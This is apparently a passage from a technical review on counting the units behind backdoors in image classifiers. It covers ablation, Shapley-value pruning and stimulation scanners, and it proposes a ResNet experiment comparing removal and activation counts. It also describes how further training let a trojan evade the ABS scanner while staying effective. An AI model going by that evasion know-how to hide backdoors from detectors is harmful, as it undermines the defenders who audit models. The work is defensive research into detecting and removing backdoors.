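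Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested groups of components in a family of image classifiers. These networks start with convolutional layers, then combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. In the smallest network, the accuracy drops from ablating each of the six attention blocks separately added up to about 3 points, while ablating all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points.

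To test whether any six disturbances of that size would do more damage together than separately, Kousar and Zia applied the same changes with the channels shuffled, preserving how the changes in different blocks lined up. This caused a drop of 7.8 points. Across three network sizes and both types of block, the real group ablations caused drops 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from single ablations, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the shuffled controls.

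This is strong evidence that testing single blocks understates the effect of a group. Kousar and Zia call the result compensation, but they did not measure whether the remaining blocks contributed more after an ablation. The ten equal channels would show an even larger difference between single and joint ablation without any compensation, since ablating any one of them does not weaken the attack and ablating all of them stops it.

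### Shapley values

Shapley values account for redundancy by measuring a channel's effect in many combinations of channels. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares this to splitting an office's energy bill according to how much each person contributed.

Let $v(C)$ be the ASR on triggered pictures when the researcher ablates every channel except those in the set $C$. The Shapley value of channel $i$, out of $n$ channels, is

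$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is how much ASR rises when the researcher restores channel $i$ while the channels in $C$ are already active. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the channels in $C$ come before $i$. The researcher could get the same number by ablating all the channels, restoring them one by one, recording the rise in ASR when channel $i$ returns, and averaging that rise over every possible order of restoration.

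In the ten-channel example with a margin of 7, the attack starts to work when the researcher restores the fourth channel, whichever one it is. Each channel is fourth in a tenth of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of one tenth of the ASR. The formula agrees. Only sets $C$ with three channels matter, there are 84 of them that exclude channel $i$, and each has a weight of $3!\,6!/10! = 1/840$, so

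$$\phi_i = \frac{84}{840} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

Ablating any one of the ten channels by itself leaves the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. In a real network, the channels' values add up to the ASR with every channel active minus the ASR with all of them ablated. If these rates are 95% and 2%, each channel gets a value of 9.3 percentage points.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the idea to the filters of convolutional networks. It used Shapley values because no other way of dividing a network's performance among its filters has three desired properties: a filter that never makes a difference gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and the values for two performance measures add up to the values for their sum. The paper tested an Inception network with 17,216 filters, using accuracy as $v$ and replacing each ablated filter's output with its mean. Ablating the ten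 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top twenty cut it to 8%. Ablating twenty random filters made no difference.

Shapley values also give credit to preempted channels. In the example with $a$ and $t$, each channel is sufficient alone, so whichever one the researcher restores first makes the attack work. Each channel therefore gets half of the ASR, even though $t$ adds nothing in the intact network. So Shapley values reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, but they do not distinguish a channel that contributes in the intact network from one that contributes only after another is lost.

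### Shapley Pruning

There are far too many orderings to try them all, so researchers sample them at random. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, used 50 orderings to find the neurons responsible for a backdoor. Their method, Shapley Pruning, first reconstructs a trigger from as few as one clean image per class. It then deletes neurons in each sampled order and records how much each deletion lowers the ASR of the reconstructed trigger.

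The method saves time by abandoning an ordering once ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%, because later deletions can make little difference. It records no value for the remaining neurons in that ordering, rather than a zero, because with only 50 orderings a few zeros could make an important neuron look unimportant just because it came late.

Discarding changes what the estimate means. In the ten-channel example, the attack fails at the seventh deletion, and the method ignores the remaining three responding channels. Each channel is seventh in a tenth of the orderings and among the first seven in seven tenths, so its average over the recorded cases is one seventh instead of one tenth. The ten values now add up to 143% of the ASR, so they are no longer shares of the attack, but they still rank the channels correctly here, which is enough for pruning.

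Guan and colleagues checked their ranking against a much slower estimate based on 5,000 orderings. Of the 50 neurons their method ranked highest, 46 were among the top 70 in the slower estimate, compared with 27 for Ghorbani and Zou's method given the same 50 orderings.

The pruning curves in the same study show that deleting about 1% of all neurons in Shapley order removed the backdoor, whereas Fine-Pruning required deleting about 25%. These percentages are of the whole network, so they are not comparable with the 68% to 82% of a single layer that Liu and colleagues reported in *Fine-Pruning*.

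Guan and colleagues also report results for a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network:

| Method | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Pruning | 86.05%, 85.63% | 99.57%, 0.06% |
| Fine-Pruning | 86.05%, 35.39% | 99.57%, 10.19% |

Both results include retraining after pruning, so the pruning curves are better evidence that the attack depended on the deleted neurons. The curves show that deleting about 1% of neurons can block the attack in these networks, although a smaller set might also be enough.

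The comparison also puts Fine-Pruning at a disadvantage, because the defender had only ten clean CIFAR-10 images. Guan and colleagues point out that with so few images, many ordinary neurons seem inactive, and Fine-Pruning deletes inactive neurons first. The shortage of data may therefore explain part of the gap between 1% and 25%.

### Why a Shapley value is neither a necessity nor a sufficiency score

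In the ten-channel example, raising the margin from 7 to 17 increases the activation count from four to nine and reduces the removal count from seven to two. Each channel's Shapley value stays at one tenth, because it depends on how the channels compare with one another, and here they are all equal.

A researcher cannot predict the effect of an ablation by adding up the channels' values. With a margin of 7, deleting three channels removes 30% of the total value but leaves the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, while deleting seven removes 70% and reduces ASR to zero.

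Unequal channels can be even more misleading. In the earlier example, one strong channel adds 6 and three weak ones add 2 each, and deleting either the strong channel or all three weak ones stops the attack. When the researcher restores the channels in random order, the strong channel completes a sufficient set unless it comes first, so its value is three quarters. The weak channels get one twelfth each, a quarter in total.

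*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues that Shapley values only summarize the more direct information given by sets of input features that are themselves necessary or sufficient. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it increases the sufficiency of a random set of other features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) finds a closer connection for whole sets of features. Searching for a small set that scores well on a combined measure of sufficiency and necessity is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on a Shapley value, but in a game with only two players. This result does not make a single channel's Shapley value a measure of either property.

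An average can also hide large effects that cancel. Ghorbani and Zou describe a case in which a network performs better with both or neither of two neurons than with only one. Suppose accuracy is 90% with both or neither and 50% with only one. Restoring a neuron lowers accuracy by 40 points if it is restored first and raises it by 40 points if it is restored second. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, even though deleting it alone from the intact network would lower accuracy by 40 points.

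A defender might prune a neuron with a Shapley value of zero for clean accuracy, assuming it is harmless. To avoid this, Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, average the absolute size of each change in accuracy, which gives 40 points in this example. They prune neurons that rank high on the ordinary Shapley value for ASR and low on this absolute value for accuracy.

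## Why removal and activation give different counts for one network

Published counts of the units behind a backdoor range from two neurons to more than 200 channels:

| Experiment | Network | Unit | Where it looked | Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning (removal) | Face, speech and traffic-sign networks | Channel | Last convolutional layer | ASR falls sharply | 68% to 82% of the layer |
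| Zheng and colleagues (removal) | 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Channel | Every layer | Weight score over 3 standard deviations above the layer's mean | At most 10% of each layer |
| Shapley Pruning (removal) | CIFAR-10 network | Neuron | Whole network | Backdoor gone | About 1% of all neurons |
| Artificial Brain Stimulation | Twelve combinations of dataset and architecture | Neuron, possibly one position in a feature map | Ten best candidates in the network | Reconstructed trigger within five points of the best | 2.0 to 8.0 neurons on average |
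| Wang and colleagues (transplant) | 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Activation | Last convolutional layer | Limit set before the search | At most 10% of the layer by default |

These experiments used different networks, triggers and training schedules. The table therefore shows how much the definitions vary, but not whether stimulation would find fewer units than removal in the same network.

Removal and activation studies count different things. Fine-Pruning and Shapley Pruning report the size of a set whose joint removal stops the attack. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) reports how many neurons individually lead to a working trigger. In the ten-channel example with a margin of 7, all ten channels contribute, the smallest blocking set has seven, the smallest sufficient set has four, and no channel is sufficient alone. Ten, seven, four and zero are therefore all defensible counts of the channels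 that carry the backdoor.

### What pushes each count up or down

In the same example, ten channels in a layer of 512 each add 2 to the target's score, and the margin is 7. The table shows the direction of each effect when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Units to activate | Units to remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| Twenty channels respond instead of ten | 4 | 17 |
| Count positions in 4 by 4 maps instead of channels | 57 | 104 |
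| Take channels in order of clean activity | 344 | 347 |
| Use pictures with margins of 3, 7 and 17, and cutoffs of 90% and 5% | 9 | 9 |
| Activate channels at twice the trigger's level | 2 | 7 |
| Ablate to the mean of a set with 10% triggered pictures | 4 | 8 |
| Test only three candidate channels | none found | none found |

By the $n-k+1$ rule, redundancy raises the removal count but not the activation count. Redundancy is a property of the network, while the other changes in the table concern how the researcher measures the network.

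Counting single positions instead of whole channels makes both counts much higher if the trigger raises all 16 positions of a channel equally, because each position then adds only an eighth of a point. The percentages barely change in this case, since 57 positions are 0.7% of the layer and four channels are 0.8%. If the trigger affects only one position in each channel, four positions are enough, which is 0.05% of the layer.

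The count also depends on which layers a study searches. Searching several layers can raise the count, because it can include units at successive steps of one route from the trigger to the label. It can also make the percentage look small, because the total number of units is larger. The main convolutional layers of an 18-layer ResNet have 3,904 channels in total, so 1% of them is 39 channels. If all 39 were in the last layer, they would make up almost 8% of it.

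A poor ranking raises both counts and hides the difference between them. When 340 silent channels are ranked first, they have no effect in either experiment, and the counts become 67% and 68% of the layer.

Results from real networks vary with the pruning method too. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.67% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 6.90% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, and 33.10% after the weight-based rule of Zheng and colleagues. On a network for German traffic signs, the ASRs were 100%, 2.96% and 92.98%, respectively. The methods do not all delete the same number of neurons, so differences in how they rank neurons explain only part of the variation.

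A stricter cutoff for attack success rate (ASR) makes both sufficient and blocking sets larger. In ABS, it lowers the count because fewer neurons qualify individually. A stopping rule based on clean accuracy can end the count before the attack fails. For example, Fine-Pruning stopped deleting channels from the traffic-sign network when its ASR was still 35%.

Activating channels more strongly than the trigger does lowers the activation count but does not change the removal count. At four times the trigger's level, any one of the ten channels adds 8, which is enough by itself. Stimulation with no upper limit would therefore identify ten individually sufficient channels, while a transplant would identify none. This could explain much of the gap between published stimulation and removal counts, although ABS partly guards against it by searching for an image that activates the neuron.

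A replacement value that leaves some of the trigger's effect in place raises the removal count. If half the reference set is triggered, each ablated channel still adds 1, and the attack works even with all ten ablated. Zeroing a channel that the trigger suppresses also raises the removal count, because it strengthens the attack. Zeroing channels that support the target class on ordinary pictures can lower it. A transplant uses no replacement value, but a keep-only test does, and using zero there can lower the activation count.

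Limiting the number of candidate neurons lowers the count or prevents the search from finding anything. In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a scanner that follows the most influential neurons from layer to layer and builds a trigger from them. They tested it on a 19-layer VGG network with a backdoor designed to evade detection. When the scanner followed one neuron per layer, the reconstructed triggers did not reliably change labels, but with three per layer, more than 65% of the altered pictures received the same label. A researcher who tried only one neuron per layer might have concluded that the network had no backdoor.

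### The closest cases of two counts on one network

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, made two counts in the same backdoored networks and repeated both as they trained the networks further. The first count was of channels that respond to the trigger. They flagged a channel if the trigger increased its total activation by a large amount relative to both its own clean value and the highest value in the layer. This rule detects only increases, so it misses channels that the trigger suppresses.

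They also counted the flagged channels from which they could build a working trigger. For each channel, they trained a small network to alter clean pictures so that the channel's activation rose, the other channels changed little, and the classifier gave the target label. They counted the channel if the altered pictures produced the target label about as often as the real trigger did.

Cheng and colleagues then added altered pictures of this kind to the training set with their correct labels and retrained the classifier. Over several rounds, the number of flagged channels in a VGG network for German traffic signs fell, especially in the early layers, and the number that yielded a working trigger fell faster. They report similar results for five other networks.

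The counts from ABS also fell. Before the further training, ABS could build triggers from one to five neurons in five of nine networks, but afterwards it could not do so in any of them. Yet Cheng and colleagues measured an ASR between 97.0% and 99.9% in the six CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks after the further training, so an attack can succeed almost every time even when the stimulation count is zero.

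Cheng and colleagues propose that the remaining channels represent the trigger only in combination. If so, training raised the number of channels needed to activate the backdoor from one to several. But the training used the output of the same kind of search that produced the count, so the networks may instead have learned to resist that search. Transplanting the triggered activations of single channels before and after training would distinguish the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues also did not ablate the flagged channels, so their experiment does not show whether the removal count changed.

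#### Three necessary neurons in a circuit of 148

A simulation of a fly's nervous system provides a clearer comparison, although it doesn't involve backdoors. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a published 4,604-neuron model of walking, based on a connectome (a map of the connections between neurons). Other researchers had already found a circuit of 148 neurons that was enough to produce the walking rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues ran this circuit with 32 random parameter settings, and it produced the rhythm every time. When they removed any one of three particular neurons, the circuit never produced the rhythm.

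The sufficient set has 148 neurons and the necessary set has only three because the search always keeps, and so never tests, 145 neurons. These are the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons that produce the output. Among the 4,459 neurons that the search could remove, the sufficient set contains only three, and they are the same three that are necessary. A backdoor study that always kept certain channels could inflate its sufficient set in the same way.

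The three neurons are necessary within the reduced circuit, which is a weaker claim than being necessary in the full simulation. If a researcher reduced the ten-channel backdoor to four channels, each of the four would become necessary, because the spare channels would be gone.

One of the three neurons has a partial substitute. When Mahdavi and colleagues replaced it with a fourth neuron, the rhythm survived in 31 of the 32 runs, but the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.017 to 0.078. The altered circuit fails at their tolerance of 0.05 but passes at 0.10, so the replaced neuron is necessary only at the stricter tolerance.

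The count also depends on whether average or worst-case performance is used. The original 148-neuron circuit had a loss of 0.332 in its worst run, despite its low average loss. Adding the fourth neuron without removing any others cut the worst loss to 0.004. If every run had to stay within 0.05, only the 149-neuron circuit of these two would pass.

The count also varied with the random seed used in the search. Mahdavi and colleagues ran one search method with seven random seeds. Five runs ended with 148 neurons, one with 319 and one with 4,046. A study with only one run could have reported any of these numbers as the size of the circuit.

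#### The closest match in a backdoored classifier

Iwahana and colleagues come closest to testing both necessity and sufficiency on the same backdoored image classifiers. They calculated a shift that gives every clean reference picture the target label, so it is sufficient for those pictures by construction. They also used the shift to rank the channels and pruned the top 20%, or about 102 of 512.

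The table gives their results for patch triggers. TinyImageNet is a set of small pictures in 200 classes.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after pruning | ASR after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37.74% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.97% | 0.00% | 0.34% |

The top 20% was a blocking set in two of the networks but not in the CIFAR-10 network. The backdoor returned after training on clean pictures in both the traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks.

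This experiment still does not give comparable counts for removal and activation. The shift is spread over the whole layer, so it does not identify a small sufficient set, and it was calculated rather than produced by the trigger. A direct comparison would apply the trigger's own changes to the top-ranked channels, one channel at a time, and record when the label changes.

A limited search found no study that reports separate removal and activation counts for the same channels in one backdoored convolutional classifier. EX-RAY copies activations in both directions, but it searches for a single mask that passes both tests. Jin and colleagues combine removal and activation in one step. In a small digit classifier, they zeroed the most influential path of neurons for the original class and inserted values from the path for another class. The classifier then gave the other label to between 86.2%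 and 96.6% of the images, depending on the class. This result does not separate the effect of removal from that of activation, and they do not say that the classifier had a backdoor.

### An experiment that would measure both

An 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 and a small patch would be enough for a direct comparison:

1. Train ten networks with the backdoor, using different random seeds. For each one, train a benign twin without poisoned pictures.
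2. Choose the last convolutional layer, after its final ReLU. All information about the picture passes through this point, and the channels' contributions to the class scores add up.
3. Split the 9,000 test pictures from non-target classes into two halves. Use one half to rank the 512 channels by $d_c$, the amount that the trigger adds to the target's score through each channel, relative to the correct class. Average this over the pictures and fix the ranking.
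4. On the other half, take the top channel, then the top two, and so on up to all 512. For each set, transplant its triggered activations into the clean copy of the same picture.
5. Ablate the same sets on the triggered pictures, once with the values from the clean copy and once with zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with 100 random sets of each size, including some with similar clean activity to the chosen channels.
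7. Repeat the experiment on the benign twins, using the same patch and ranking method.

The researcher should record how many pictures receive the target label, how many receive their original label, and how the class scores change. For zero ablation, the researcher should also report clean accuracy for each class. The researcher should not retrain any of the networks after an ablation, because retraining can restore the attack.

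The experiment would need little computing beyond the training, because the researcher can store the channel averages for each clean and triggered picture and use them to calculate the result of every transplant and ablation.

Removal replaces a channel's activations either with zero or with their values from the clean copy. With clean-copy values, removing the top 100 channels must give exactly the same result as transplanting the other 412, so a mismatch would indicate a bug in the code. Comparing this removal curve with the one for zero shows how much the replacement value matters. Zero ablation is also needed to test whether the channels help with ordinary classification, because replacing a clean picture's activations with their own values changes nothing.

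The benign twins control for the way the ranking selects channels. A patch slightly changes the activations of a benign network too, and some of these changes happen to favour "airplane". Transplanting only those changes might make the network label a few pictures "airplane" even though the complete patch does not. If the same number of channels had a similar effect in a backdoored network and its twin, the result would be weak evidence about the backdoor.

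Using several seeds matters more than adding pictures. With 4,500 held-out pictures, the standard error of a rate near 50% is already less than one percentage point. But even if all ten backdoored networks showed the same pattern, the 95% upper limit on the share of such networks without it would be about 26%. The researcher should therefore report the counts for each network as well as the average.

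#### What each kind of wiring predicts

At a cutoff of 50% for both tests, different kinds of wiring should give different results:

| Wiring | Channels to transplant | Channels to remove | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant channel | One | One | Testing channels singly finds it both ways |
| Interchangeable channels with a small margin | Few | Many | No single removal stops the attack |
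| Channels that must act together | Many | Few | No small set is sufficient |
| Important suppressed channels | Varies | Fewer with clean values than with zero | Zeroing some channels strengthens the attack |
| Channels shared with normal classification | Varies | Varies | Zeroing them lowers clean accuracy |
| Effect spread thinly over the layer | Many | Many | Chosen sets do little better than random ones |

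A network could show more than one of these patterns. For example, its important channels could be interchangeable and also help with normal classification.

Mahdavi and colleagues found an example of the last pattern in another simulation, of a fly nerve circuit with 2,488 neurons. Removing 276 chosen neurons caused a loss of 0.490, and removing 276 random ones caused a loss of 0.502. All the neurons in this model excite one another, so the result may not apply to the real circuit. A removal count for such a network would be accurate, but it would not identify any special set of neurons.

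The two counts also help check whether the channels contribute equally. If they do, the counts should add up to one more than the number of contributing channels. A lower total suggests that a few strong channels dominate. Suppose one channel adds 6, three others add 2 each, and the margin is 7. If the strongest channels are activated or removed first, activating two produces the target label and removing one stops the attack. The counts add up to three, which would imply two contributing channels under the equal-contribution rule, although there are four.

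In the network of Abad and colleagues, 60% of the trigger's average effect made the target label about 90% probable. This gives a rough forecast for a patch backdoor. If the channels contributed equally and their effects added up, transplanting about 60% of the responding channels should be enough to trigger the backdoor in most pictures. Removing 40% should then leave most attacks working, and removing somewhat more should begin to stop them. The activation and removal counts could therefore be much closer in one network than the published figures suggest.

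The researcher could distinguish compensation from redundancy by repeating the experiment one block earlier and comparing the final channels' contributions before and after each ablation.
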